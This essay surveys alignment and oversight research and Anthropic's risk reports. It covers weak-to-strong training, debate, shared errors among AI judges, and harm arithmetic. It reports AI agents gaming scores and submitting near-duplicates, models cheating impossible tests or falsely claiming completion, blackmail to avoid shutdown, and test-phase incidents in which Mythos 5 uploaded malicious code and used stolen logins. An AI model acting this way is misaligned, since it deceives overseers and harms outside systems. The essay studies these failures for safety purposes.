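Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) wanted to study this problem before models surpassed people. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, they used a weak model in place of the human supervisor and a strong model in place of the superhuman system. They trained the weak model on correct answers and had it label new examples, which it did with some mistakes. They then trained the strong model on those labels. For comparison, they trained a copy of the strong model on correct answers, which gave a ceiling for its performance.

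Their measure is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor)

If the weak supervisor scores 60, the student 74 and the ceiling is 80, the student has closed 14 of the 20 points between supervisor and ceiling, so the PGR is 0.7. A student that only matches its supervisor gets 0, and one that reaches the ceiling gets 1. The score that Chen and colleagues used in August for fixing alignment faults has the same form.

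A strong model can outperform the weaker teacher whose answers it learns from. Burns and colleagues suggest that the strong model already has most of the relevant knowledge from training on text, so the teacher only has to show it which task to do. For example, a model that can write complicated code probably also has some grasp of whether the code follows the user's instructions.

The students beat their teachers in nearly every test, but by very different amounts. On 22 sets of language questions, a GPT-4 model with a teacher at the level of the much weaker GPT-2 typically recovered about half the gap. It recovered nearly 80 percent when the training also rewarded it for trusting its own confident answers over the teacher's. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost none of the gap with the weakest teachers, but could recover more than 40 percent when teacher and student were closer in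 ability. Students did worst at predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, usually recovering about 10 percent of the gap. That task is the closest of the three to how companies train models on human judgments.

The experiment is probably easier than the real problem. A superhuman model's training data will include a great deal of human writing, so the model may be very good at copying human errors, whereas there was no particular reason for GPT-4 to be good at copying a small model's errors. GPT-4's training data also included people's correct answers to similar questions. Nobody has written down the answers that only a superhuman model could find, so they may be harder to get from the model.

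### Claude's search for better training methods

In April 2026, Anthropic had AI agents look for better weak-to-strong methods. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) used two small open models, a teacher with half a billion parameters and a student with 4 billion. The main task was again to predict which chatbot answers people prefer.

Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier work, and their best PGR was 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then took over. Each had its own workspace and shared its findings with the others in a forum. The copies could propose ideas, train models and send predictions to a server that returned a PGR. After five days and 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000, they had reached a PGR of 0.97.

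Wen and colleagues had given each copy a different, deliberately vague starting point. Without these, the copies soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, although they still got almost triple the human result. Prescribing a fixed workflow also hurt performance. The agents did better when they could test an idea with a small experiment before deciding whether to run a full one.

The comparison with people somewhat favors Claude. If they worked eight hours a day, the two researchers spent about 110 hours on existing methods. The agents had seven times as long, looked for new methods and could ask for a score as often as they liked, so they were in effect practicing on the test. Even so, going from 0.23 to 0.97 is a large improvement on the kind of task where Burns and colleagues had the least success.

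The agents also tried to game the measure. On mathematics problems, one noticed that the most common answer was usually right and told the student to choose it, ignoring the teacher. On coding problems, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked, which also made the teacher unnecessary. Others trained with many random starting points and kept the luckiest result, or worked out some of the hidden answers from changes in their scores. The researchers had not predicted these tricks. They caught and disqualified such entries, but when they patched the test, the agents found new tricks.

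The methods carried over better to some settings than to others. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, the latter about twice the human baseline. The second-best got 0.75 on mathematics but made coding worse. A trial on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training systems produced a half-point improvement, which could easily be chance. Anthropic's summary says this trial used the most effective method, but the full study describes one with a PGR of 0.78, so the 0.97 method may never have been tested at that scale.

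A deeper limitation is that calculating a PGR requires correct answers. The agents' methods didn't need those answers for training, but the server needed them to score every attempt during the search for methods. If a superhuman model worked on a problem that nobody can solve, there would be no ceiling to measure against. Researchers would have to find a method using problems with known answers, then trust it on the others. Anthropic hopes that good enough methods could be used this way to train models to judge fuzzy research, but the disappointing result on Sonnet 4 is a reason for caution about how well a method will generalize.

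### The odds when the overseer is weaker

In weak-to-strong training, the strong model isn't trying to fool anybody. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied the less friendly case, in which oversight is a contest between a weaker overseer and a stronger system that wants to get past it. They start from the Elo formula used in chess:

P(overseer wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((S − O)/400))

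Here O is the overseer's rating and S is the stronger system's rating. If S is 400 points higher than O, the overseer's chance is 1/11, or about 9 percent. If S is 800 points higher, the chance is about 1 percent.

Oversight need not follow these odds, because the two sides have different jobs. A guard at a building's only exit may stop a much smarter burglar. Engels and colleagues therefore rated each model separately in the two roles of four games and compared these ratings with its general ability. They expect skill in a role to stay flat until a model is capable enough to play, then rise linearly with general ability, and level off when further intelligence no longer helps. Oversight then depends on which side starts higher and whose skill rises faster. In their debate game, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters did not become harder to judge. In a game about hidden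 faults in programs, greater ability helped the side hiding the fault more than the side looking for it, though mainly because the altered programs were more likely to work at all.

An overseer can also use models of intermediate ability. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Suppose a game favors the overseer by 400 points when both sides are equally capable, and the system to be overseen is 800 points ahead in general ability, with each point of general ability worth one point in the game for either side. In a single contest, the overseer is 400 points behind and has a 9 percent chance of winning. With one model halfway between them, there are two even contests, and the chance of winning both is 25 percent. Dividing the gap into four steps raises the chance of winning every contest to 33 percent. With eight steps it falls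 to 27 percent, because the added chances to fail outweigh the greater safety of each step.

The table gives the success rates that Engels and colleagues calculated for a gap of 400 points in general ability, using the best number of steps for each game.

| Game | The overseer's task | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Help a group find the one player secretly working against it | 13.5% |
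| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is defending the true answer | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a hidden fault in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep an AI from escaping in a role-played scenario | 9.4% |

Even the 51.7 percent rate for debate, by far the highest of the four games, is close to useless, because a judge who flipped a coin would be right half the time. The rates for all four games fall further as the gap grows. They don't estimate how often a company's oversight would fail, because the models, which included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, were far weaker than today's and tried to win only because their instructions said so. A company also doesn't have to rely on a single contest. It can keep records, limit what a system has access to and combine several kinds of checks. The finding that oversight depends on the design of the task as well as on the gap in ability should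 still apply, and companies can choose tasks that favor the overseer.

### Newer tests of debate

Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems smarter than people. Two equally capable systems argue for opposite answers before a weaker judge. The hope is that exposing a false argument is easier than defending one, so the honest side has an advantage even if the judge couldn't have found the answer alone.

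Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested a simplified form of debate on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. One model proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. In three of the five model pairings, having a critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on a measure that counts right and wrong solutions equally. In the other two, it made no difference.

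The critic helped when it was clearly better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked its objections. In the two failed pairings, the judge mostly summarized the objections instead of checking them. Most of the benefit came from the judge approving fewer wrong solutions, and a single critique worked as well as a longer debate. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but a company could test whether its own models meet both conditions before relying on a critic.

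These problems have answers that a computer can verify. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose questions closer to the situation of a person judging claims beyond their knowledge, about scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. Copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated two statements, one true and one false. Non-experts chose between the statements before and after reading the debate, and the share of correct choices rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. When a single AI adviser argued for one answer instead, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent. The five experiments with people had 507 participants in total.

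This is encouraging, but less so than it sounds. Carro and colleagues had arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the topic, and the debate group began below the 50 percent expected from guessing. More than half of its improvement only brought it up to that level. Groups that used weighted votes did better, improving from 45.8 to 65.3 percent.

AI judges had mixed results. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85 to 90 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85 to 79 percent, though the drop could be chance. This matters because training a model can take far more verdicts than people could supply, so AI judges would have to give most of them. Carro and colleagues also review early work on training models through debate. In one study it reduced cheating compared with ordinary AI feedback, but in another the debaters learned to exploit the judge.

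### Having AI do the alignment research first

None of these methods is ready to supervise a system far beyond human ability. One plan is to avoid needing them for that at first. Developers would build a model about as good as the best human alignment researchers, make sure that they can trust it, and have many copies of it work out how to align much stronger systems. Jan Leike of Anthropic defends this plan in *Alignment is not solved* (2026), as does the philosopher Joe Carlsmith in an essay from April 2025, *Can we safely automate alignment research?*

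Carlsmith argues that building a trustworthy AI alignment researcher is no harder than having people align a superintelligence by themselves, because an aligned superintelligence would itself be such a researcher. If people could solve the full problem alone, they could also solve it with help from these AI researchers, probably much faster. Speed is a large part of the appeal, because if AI accelerates the development of more capable models while alignment still depends on a small number of slow humans, the humans may run out of time.

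Leike adds that people can still read and understand what a human-level researcher does, because alignment research is their own field. This is a good answer to the problem of superhuman work, but not to the problem of volume. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* (2026) describes three of Arcadia Impact's own runs. In each, four to six Claude agents worked for about 16 hours and produced a couple of hundred submissions, writing in denser jargon as the run went on. A researcher who knew the task well judged one run a success and missed that an agent had submitted more than ten near-duplicates in the hope of a lucky score. The researcher on another run made the opposite mistake, dismissing a rerun that contained some real work. On parts of the work, the agents were at roughly the level the plan calls for, and people already had trouble saying what the agents had done.

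### Whether the researcher can be both trustworthy and useful

The plan needs a model capable enough to do original research and trustworthy enough that people can use the results. The worst failure would be scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals of its own. A scheming model could sabotage the research or deliberately do mediocre work.

Leike's evidence for trusting AI models comes mainly from audits in which one AI system tries to provoke another into misbehaving and a third judges the result. By this measure, Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, was much better aligned than the Claude models released that May. Fairly simple changes to training produced much of the improvement. Leike concluded that the models' recognition of the tests had a fairly minor effect on how well they behaved.

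Later models still misbehave in ways that matter for research. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own reports on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29 percent of cases. Many research tasks turn out to be impossible, and a system that can't admit an experiment failed is of little use. In one of Arcadia Impact's runs, agents had to gather evidence for a blog post that AI judges would score. The agents found the scores noisy and kept resubmitting the same text to get a higher one, even after people told them to try something new. Arcadia Impact had also told them which conclusion to argue for, which may have suggested that honesty wasn't the goal.

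Carlsmith thought it quite unlikely that the models of April 2025 were scheming, and expected the first capable AI researchers to be built in similar ways if they came soon. If they did scheme, developers could try to detect this and train it away. As a temporary and dangerous last resort, developers could give such models only research that people can check very thoroughly. But they would then lose the models' help with the alignment research that is harder to check, which is where they need it most.

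### Whether people can evaluate conceptual work

Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. Some work aims to improve a number, such as a model's error in predicting text. Most empirical science is less clear-cut to evaluate, but experiments and predictions eventually settle many of its disputes. Conceptual research, such as philosophy or arguments about what a future AI might do, has no such test, so people evaluate it by thinking and arguing, and often continue to disagree. Carlsmith expects AI to take over empirical alignment research fairly well and is most worried about the conceptual part.

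Carlsmith's reply to this worry is to automate empirical research first. Many automated researchers could then run experiments on debate, study how models behave in new situations and examine models' internal workings. This work would give people better tools for evaluating conceptual research. Building the first trustworthy automated researcher might not require any major conceptual advance that people can't test.

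Leike is similarly optimistic but reports that Anthropic had not made much progress on hard fuzzy tasks, despite working on them for a good part of 2025. To get around this, Leike proposes that researchers turn more questions into measurable ones, as weak-to-strong training does with the PGR. They can also let models try many ideas, including ones that a person with better taste would skip, and then have the models repeat the most interesting results several times. Decisions that require taste also take up very little of researchers' time at present.

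That last point is weaker than it looks. In the earlier example of a five-step project, choosing the problem was only one step, yet it determined whether the model or the person did better overall. Repeating an experiment can show that a result is real, but not that the researchers have interpreted it correctly. Arcadia Impact's most successful run is slight evidence against relying too much on scores. The agents reached the maximum score almost at once. With no higher score to pursue, they designed harder tests for themselves and produced a useful result.

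A stronger objection, from Bowkis and colleagues, is that judging whether the next model is safe requires combining all the evidence, which is a fuzzy task even if every experiment was clear-cut. Suppose ten studies all find that a model is safe, but all ten assume the same theory of how models behave, and that theory has a 10 percent chance of being wrong. If it is wrong, all ten studies fail, so an eleventh that makes the same assumption adds almost nothing. Carlsmith accepts that a safety case is partly conceptual and doubts only that people would need much help from AI to write the first one. His doubt seems reasonable for a model of about human ability, because human researchers could still follow the evidence. It becomes less plausible with each later model, as AI systems produce more of the studies and eventually choose what to measure.

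### When reviewers share the authors' errors

If people can't read everything, AI reviewers will have to do most of the checking. They will help less if they miss the same faults as each other or as the AI that did the work.

Suppose each of three reviewers misses 20 percent of faults. If their mistakes are independent, 0.8 percent of faults get past all three. Now suppose 15 percent of faults are invisible to all three, because they learned from similar data, and each reviewer misses about 6 percent of the rest. Each still misses 20 percent overall, but about 15 percent of faults now get past all three, nearly 19 times as many as before. Testing the reviewers one at a time would not distinguish these two cases.

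Measurements suggest that AI judges do share many errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten AI judges. A standard formula for the number of independent judges that would be equally informative is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the correlation. With ten judges and a correlation of 0.21, the result is about 3.5, as Hossain and colleagues report. Adding more judges soon stops helping, because at that correlation even a million of them would be worth fewer than five independent ones.

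Using better models may make this worse. The most accurate judges that Hossain and colleagues tested had even more closely correlated errors, including between models from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) had found the same tendency a year earlier, with the strongest correlations among accurate models and those that share a developer or a basic design. A company that replaces a weak reviewer with a strong one will usually catch more faults, but the remaining faults are more likely to be ones that no available model can detect.

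Letting the reviewers talk to each other is not a sure remedy. When Carro and colleagues had panels of similar AI judges discuss a question, judges in the minority switched to the majority's answer more often when they were right than when they were wrong. The pattern reversed when the panels were made up of different models, which is some reason to use a mix of models even if one is the best reviewer on its own.

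Human researchers also share training and fashions, and whole fields have been wrong together, but Bowkis and colleagues expect shared mistakes to be a worse problem when AIs do the research. Copies of a model have identical weights, and training on human approval tends to remove the mistakes that people notice and leave the ones they don't. Some of those mistakes may be unlike any that a human colleague would make, so reviewers wouldn't think to look for them.

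Hossain and colleagues recommend measuring shared errors on a small set of examples whose correct answers are known. This works for tasks with clear answers, but no such examples exist for a question such as whether a new kind of model is safe. Bowkis and colleagues suggest some substitutes. Researchers could use finished projects whose results came out too late for the models to have read about them, or questions that experts can answer and the reviewers can't. One team could also plant errors in a collection of papers and count how many another team finds with AI help. A company that ran such a trial would learn how well its reviewers catch the errors that people know how to plant, which is probably an upper limit on how well they catch other errors.

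## Why unknown risks can grow while alignment improves

Some faults will get past any mix of people, tests and AI reviewers a company uses. According to Premise 4, the total expected harm from these faults will grow even if each model is better aligned than the one before. This can happen because "better aligned" usually means that a model goes wrong less often, while total harm also depends on how much the model does and how much damage each fault can cause.

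### Three factors in expected harm

The expected harm over some period, such as a month, is

expected harm = consequential actions × rate of undetected faults × average harm per fault

A consequential action is one that could do damage if it went wrong, such as changing the code that trains the next model. Suppose a model takes a million such actions a month, one in 100,000 contains a fault that nobody notices, and each fault does $1,000 of damage on average. That makes 10 undetected faults and $10,000 of expected harm a month.

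Suppose its successor has one fifth of the fault rate. Because people trust it more and it works faster, it takes 20 times as many actions. It also has more skill and wider access, so each fault does three times as much damage. There are now 40 undetected faults a month, and the expected harm is $120,000, which is 12 times as much as before:

20 × 1/5 × 3 = 12

In general, if the number of actions changes by a factor of a, the rate of undetected faults by r and the average harm by s, expected harm grows whenever

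a × r × s > 1

In the example, expected harm would fall only if the fault rate dropped to less than a sixtieth of its old value, so even a fivefold improvement in alignment would be far from enough.

The example assumes that oversight still misses the same share of faults. If the new model's work is harder to check, the share it misses might rise from 10 to 40 percent. The model makes a fifth as many faults per action, but oversight would miss four times the share of them, so undetected faults per action would fall by only a fifth. Expected harm would then rise 48-fold. Premise 3 therefore makes premise 4 more likely, but premise 4 could be true without it.

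In the original example, the harm per action falls by 40 percent. If the benefits grow in proportion to the number of actions, people might reasonably accept 12 times the total harm in return for 20 times the useful work. This is a good reply for damage that people can repair or insure against, but it fails for irreversible catastrophes, which are the harms that worry the people who make the original argument.

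The average harm per fault is the hardest factor to estimate, because rare disasters can make up most of it. If 999 of every 1,000 undetected faults cost $1,000 each and the other costs $100 million, the average is about $101,000. Someone who studied 100 past faults would have a 90 percent chance of seeing only the $1,000 ones and so underestimating the average a hundredfold.

Anthropic has compared its models to mountain guides, in a passage quoted in the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. A careful, experienced guide can put clients in greater danger than a careless novice, because the clients follow the expert up harder mountains. But clients can also choose an easier mountain. Similarly, a company decides how many actions a model takes and what it can access, so it could give a better model the same work as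 the old one and use all of the improvement to reduce risk, though few companies would build a more capable model and then limit it in this way.

### What a clean test record can show

Nobody can directly count faults that nobody has noticed. Developers instead test a model and count its failures. Suppose a model passes 10,000 tests without a single failure, and the tests are independent and representative of real use. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is

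(1 − p)^10,000

If a system's true failure rate is 3 in 10,000, it has about a 5 percent chance of passing 10,000 independent tests without a failure. A developer who sees 10,000 clean tests can therefore be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. More generally, after n clean tests, the upper bound at that confidence level is roughly 3/n.

A failure rate at that bound would mean 3,000 failures in ten million uses. The true number might be far lower, even zero, but the tests can't rule out 3,000. Lowering the bound to one failure in ten million uses would take about 30 million clean tests. If a new model takes 20 times as many actions and each failure does three times the damage, the developer needs 60 times as many clean tests to keep the same upper bound on expected harm.

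A clean test record also does little to distinguish a good model from a better one. A model that fails once in 100,000 uses has a 90 percent chance of passing all 10,000 tests, and one that fails a fifth as often has a 98 percent chance. A developer would usually see two perfect records, so it could not confirm that the second model was five times safer.

These figures assume ideal tests. If the 10,000 tests are 100 slight variations on each of 100 situations, and the model handles either all or none of the variations on a given situation, the developer has in effect run 100 tests. The upper bound is then about 3 in 100.

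The bound is even weaker if the model behaves differently in tests than in real use. Suppose it recognizes 90 percent of the tests and always behaves well in those, whatever it would do in real use. Only the other 1,000 tests are then evidence about real use, so the bound rises to 3 in 1,000, or 30,000 failures in ten million uses. If the model recognizes every test, a clean record sets no bound. Developers can estimate how often a model recognizes tests, but they can't be sure they notice every time.

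Engineers can trust a bridge without counting failures over 30 million truck crossings because they have a good theory of how bridges carry weight. Nobody has a comparable theory of neural networks. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests its alignment work, discusses examining models' internal workings as a possible substitute. Hubinger expects that judging models by their behavior will get harder as they become more capable, but sees no similar reason why examining their internals must get harder too. A more capable model may be better at acting well in a test but no better at avoiding thoughts about the test.

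### Anthropic's risk report on Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 7, 2026) covers Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic used heavily itself but gave to only a small group of customers. Anthropic called it the best-aligned model it had released so far. Yet it rated the overall risk as "very low, but higher than for previous models," because Mythos Preview was much more capable, worked with less supervision and was better at getting around restrictions. The rating rose even though Anthropic considered its monitoring and alignment tests better than before.

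Anthropic considered six ways in which a misaligned model inside the company could contribute to a later catastrophe, such as deliberately doing poor safety research. For each, it judged how likely the model was to try and how likely it was to succeed. It admitted that "we don't believe the space of such risks is deeply understood," but claimed that these six dangers and similar ones make up the vast majority of the relevant risk. It's hard to see how anyone could be confident of that without a deep understanding of the possible risks.

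The assessment also leaves out honest mistakes by the AI and deliberate misuse by people. For example, it would not count an agent that misled the whole company by running a badly planned experiment in good faith. In its earlier report on Opus 4.6, Anthropic had listed innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations as a possible cause of harm.

In a revised *Alignment Risk Update* published on April 10, Anthropic changed what it expected of future models. The original said that Anthropic would have to make faster progress on reducing risks to keep them low, and added, "we also believe we have an achievable path to doing so." The revision replaces the quoted statement with a belief in "an achievable path to significant improvement" for "at least the alignment failure modes we have identified in Mythos Preview."

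This version is weaker because it covers only kinds of failure that Anthropic already knows about, and because it promises improvement rather than a path to keeping risks low. Similarly, Anthropic's statement near the end that it sees no fundamental barriers now applies only to "current and near-future capability levels." In its list of changes, Anthropic explains that these passages are about failures like those it found in Mythos Preview, "not all future alignment risks." Anthropic therefore offered no assurance about keeping unknown risks low in future models. But it didn't change its rating of the current risk, so the revision isn't evidence that it had discovered a new danger.

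The ratings had been moving slowly in one direction. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, gave the first one.

| Rating published | Models | Overall risk from misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Anthropic's deployed models of summer 2025 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
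| August 2026 | Mythos 5 and an unreleased "Model 2" | Low |

These assessments show that the developer with the most detailed public assessments thinks its risk has increased. Nobody can calculate from them how fast the risk has grown, because they are the company's qualitative judgments of its own models and what they cover has changed.

Part of the increase may reflect Anthropic's uncertainty. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributed the August rating to recent cybersecurity incidents and said it was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 because its most concrete tests no longer registered gains in capability. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) also describes growing uncertainty at the company. Unknown risk is an expectation, so it can rise because developers understand a model less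 well, even if the model is no more dangerous.

Safeguards can have unknown faults too. In August, Anthropic disclosed that a classifier (an automated filter) had a gap in its coverage for eleven months, which affected the company's rating for one kind of chemical and biological risk. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that the company hadn't noticed the gap earlier. Any estimate Anthropic made during those months relied on protection that was partly missing.

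### Four incidents that the audits did not predict

On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into other organizations' systems during tests of their hacking skills. It had found them by searching about 141,000 test transcripts. In August, while gathering records for an outside investigation by METR, it found transcripts that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. An early version of Opus 4.6 had caused it in January, about seven months before anyone noticed. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

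All four incidents happened in exercises from the same outside partner. The instructions told Claude that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In the worst incident, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository. Fifteen systems installed it, and Mythos 5 used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database.

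Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude kept writing that its surroundings were simulated. After a longer investigation, Anthropic concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in whatever way allowed them to continue, and had been willing to risk harm to finish a task. When researchers reran Mythos 5 with clearer signs that the systems were real, its behavior barely changed until the evidence was unambiguous.

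Before release, Anthropic had found Mythos 5 roughly as well aligned as Opus 4.8 and slightly behind Mythos Preview. In its later review, Anthropic wrote that its auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present." It then built a simulated exercise like the real ones, in which the only solution lay outside the permitted systems. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs, compared with 39 percent for Opus 4.8.

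More tests of the old kind would not have solved this problem, because Anthropic had never run a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution. At a rate of 82 percent, two runs of such an exercise would have had a 97 percent chance of exposing the behavior. A failure can therefore be extremely rare across all of a model's work and still be likely in one unusual situation.

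The 82 percent comes from tests in which an automated auditor was actively trying to provoke bad behavior, so it isn't an estimate for ordinary use. Nobody knows how often such situations arise outside tests. The models also took the harmful actions only after stating that at least some of what they encountered was fake, which was true. Tests can therefore make a model look worse than it is in real use, not only better.

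The history of Mythos 5 is also evidence against the assumption that each model is better aligned than the last. Anthropic trained two versions, one with extra exercises that taught it to respect boundaries and one without. The version without the exercises scored slightly worse on alignment, within the usual variation between training runs, but employees found it much more usable, so Anthropic released it. Anthropic now considers this a mistake. Its newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, took severely harmful actions in 31 and 33 percent of runs, so alignment on this test got much worse with one model and much better with the next.

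For premise 4, the incidents are good evidence that serious faults can pass a developer's audits. They aren't evidence that models secretly pursue goals of their own, since Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempts by the models to hide what they had done. Anthropic thinks behavior like that in the incidents is unlikely in ordinary use, where its safeguards would also apply. But it expects that the same kind of misalignment could cause more extreme harm in more capable systems.

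### Whether the steps between models are growing

Like Leike, Hubinger thinks that most current models are pretty well aligned and that developers haven't yet faced the hard part of the problem. The misaligned behavior they have found so far has been easy to recognize. Hubinger is most concerned about training models on long real-world projects, such as running a company, because this rewards them for gaining money and influence. At the beginning of 2024, Hubinger gave this a 20 to 25 percent chance of becoming a catastrophic problem. By November 2025, developers had done little training of this kind.

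Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports a more optimistic view from Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who quit his job in AI safety because he thinks current strategies will be enough. He argues that developers can learn from many failed attempts at alignment, because progress is smooth and no single new model will suddenly gain decisive power. In the discussion of Hubinger's essay, he compared the process to mathematical induction, because each aligned model can help align the next, which is only a little smarter.

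Hubinger agreed that this was the main hope, but replied that progress is a smooth exponential, so the gap between one model and the next keeps growing. If successive models can complete tasks that take 2, 4, 8 and 16 hours, the gaps between them are 2, 4 and 8 hours. An overseer that could manage the first gap might fail at the third, even without a sudden jump in progress.

Another participant, who had worked on the Epoch Capabilities Index, objected that this depends on the units. The same steps are equal when counted in doublings. Capability on the index had risen by a roughly constant amount each year, and companies were releasing models more often, so the steps between releases might even be shrinking. Hubinger answered that revenue from AI was growing exponentially too, and that overseeing a smarter system doesn't always divide into easier tasks.

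Neither side has a scale with equal units, as Lewis argued about capability in general. For oversight, the better unit depends on what makes checking hard. In the contest that Engels and colleagues studied, an overseer's chance of success depends on the difference between two Elo ratings. If both ratings rose by the same amount, that chance would stay the same, however fast the model's task length in hours grew. But if the difficulty is the amount of work somebody has to read, growth in hours is the relevant measure, because a model that completes 16-hour tasks produces more to read than one that completes 2-hour tasks.

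The steps between models have been irregular. In April, Anthropic judged that the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview was larger than those between earlier releases, so it gave less weight to its older models' good record. Axios reports that the later step to Model 2 was smaller. If AI has doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, as METR estimates, the steps will double on any measure of progress unless the company releases models twice as often, which would halve the time available to study each one.

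Even equal steps in capability could become dangerous at a certain level. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, quoted in Transformer, expects problems to be especially likely when AI systems become more powerful than humans, because they can then do many more things, including deceiving people. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research similarly thinks that "lots of stuff starts breaking down" once models are far above human ability. If they are right, a long record of small, successful steps below that level would be weak evidence that steps above it would be safe.

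### Correcting models one step at a time

Leike draws the opposite conclusion from gradual progress. In *Alignment is not solved*, he expects an automated alignment researcher to come from many small improvements to existing models, so developers can improve their safeguards along with the models. He describes one success with models that, in tests, blackmailed people or did similar things to avoid a shutdown or reach a goal. Anthropic added some examples and exercises to its training, and the rate of this behavior fell to essentially zero from Claude Sonnet 4.5 onward.

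How well this works depends on how soon people find a fault. In the earlier example, expected harm rises from $10,000 a month with the old model to $120,000 a month with the new one. If developers took six months to find and fix the old model's faults, the damage would come to $60,000. With the new model, they would have to find and fix the faults within two weeks to keep the damage to that amount. Developers can therefore make up for a higher rate of harm by correcting faults sooner, as long as the harm builds up gradually and someone notices it.

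The cybersecurity incidents provide some support for Leike. Anthropic found the behavior, added tests for it and expanded its alignment training, and its newer models behave better. But the fault from January remained unknown for seven months. During that time, Anthropic put several more capable models to use without knowing there was a fault to correct.

Small steps can also pass faults from one model to the next. Suppose each new model has a 2 percent chance of acquiring a serious hidden fault, perhaps through training data that an older model wrote, and nobody corrects these faults. After ten models, the chance of at least one such fault is about 18 percent. The induction argument works only if each model is good enough at finding its predecessors' mistakes as well as preserving their good qualities.

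### Whether hidden misalignment stays within bounds

The computer scientist Boaz Barak drew his impressions of AI safety as informal charts in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026). One shows alignment improving as capability increases, but more slowly than the rising stakes require. Another shows scheming remaining low. Barak calls this perhaps the most important good news so far, because developers can use models to monitor other models as long as the models don't collude.

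Critics objected that Barak was confusing detected misalignment with actual misalignment. He replied with further scenarios. In the one he considers most likely, tests and monitoring miss some things, but the gap between observed and actual alignment has a limit. In a worse one, models begin to pursue hidden long-term goals as they become more capable. In the worst, they already have such goals, and people will find out too late.

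One commenter pointed out that developers keep training against whatever misalignment they can see, so a model will come to look aligned whether or not it is. Improving test results therefore can't by themselves prove that little misalignment remains hidden, though the objection doesn't show that there is a lot. Anthropic's fix for blackmail is open to this doubt. The case for the fix would be stronger if the models also improved in situations that nobody had trained them for, and there is some evidence that they have. Biased reasoning of the kind Mythos 5 showed had been declining across most of Anthropic's models before the company was tracking it closely.

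Even if Barak is right about the limit, unknown risk can grow. Suppose the rate of undetected faults never exceeds one in 100,000. If the number of actions rises 20-fold and the harm per fault triples, the most harm these faults could be expected to do rises 60-fold. To keep that harm from rising, the limit has to fall as fast as the stakes grow. Barak accepts something close to this. When a commenter asked about the scale of the graphs, he said that when capability increases tenfold, the probability of error should fall by some factor. His disagreement with Hubinger is therefore mainly about how likely models are to turn against their overseers, since both think alignment has to improve faster than it does now.

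### When AI helps find the faults

More capable AI can also reduce each part of the harm formula. It can find faults in other models' work, which lowers the rate of undetected faults. It can repair software that a misaligned model might attack, which lowers the harm from each fault.

When Anthropic scanned its 481 million transcripts, a first filter flagged 9.2 million, and Claude reviewed those. At five minutes each, the review would have taken a person nearly 400 years of full-time work. However, the earlier, smaller search had also relied on AI agents, and it missed the transcripts with the fourth incident. Anthropic later tested several monitors on the incidents. New action-blocking monitors reliably caught the behavior, but one that reviews records afterward would probably have missed the Mythos 5 case.

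On the defensive side, *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Mythos Preview found "thousands" of serious vulnerabilities in operating systems, browsers and other software, 99 percent of which were still unfixed at the time. Finding a flaw doesn't make software safer until someone fixes it, and another model may find and exploit it first. AI can also help with the repairs, so defenders could eventually gain the advantage. That would do more to limit damage from hacking than from bad safety research, because a software patch can't correct a mistaken belief about whether a model is safe.

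### Data that could settle the disagreement

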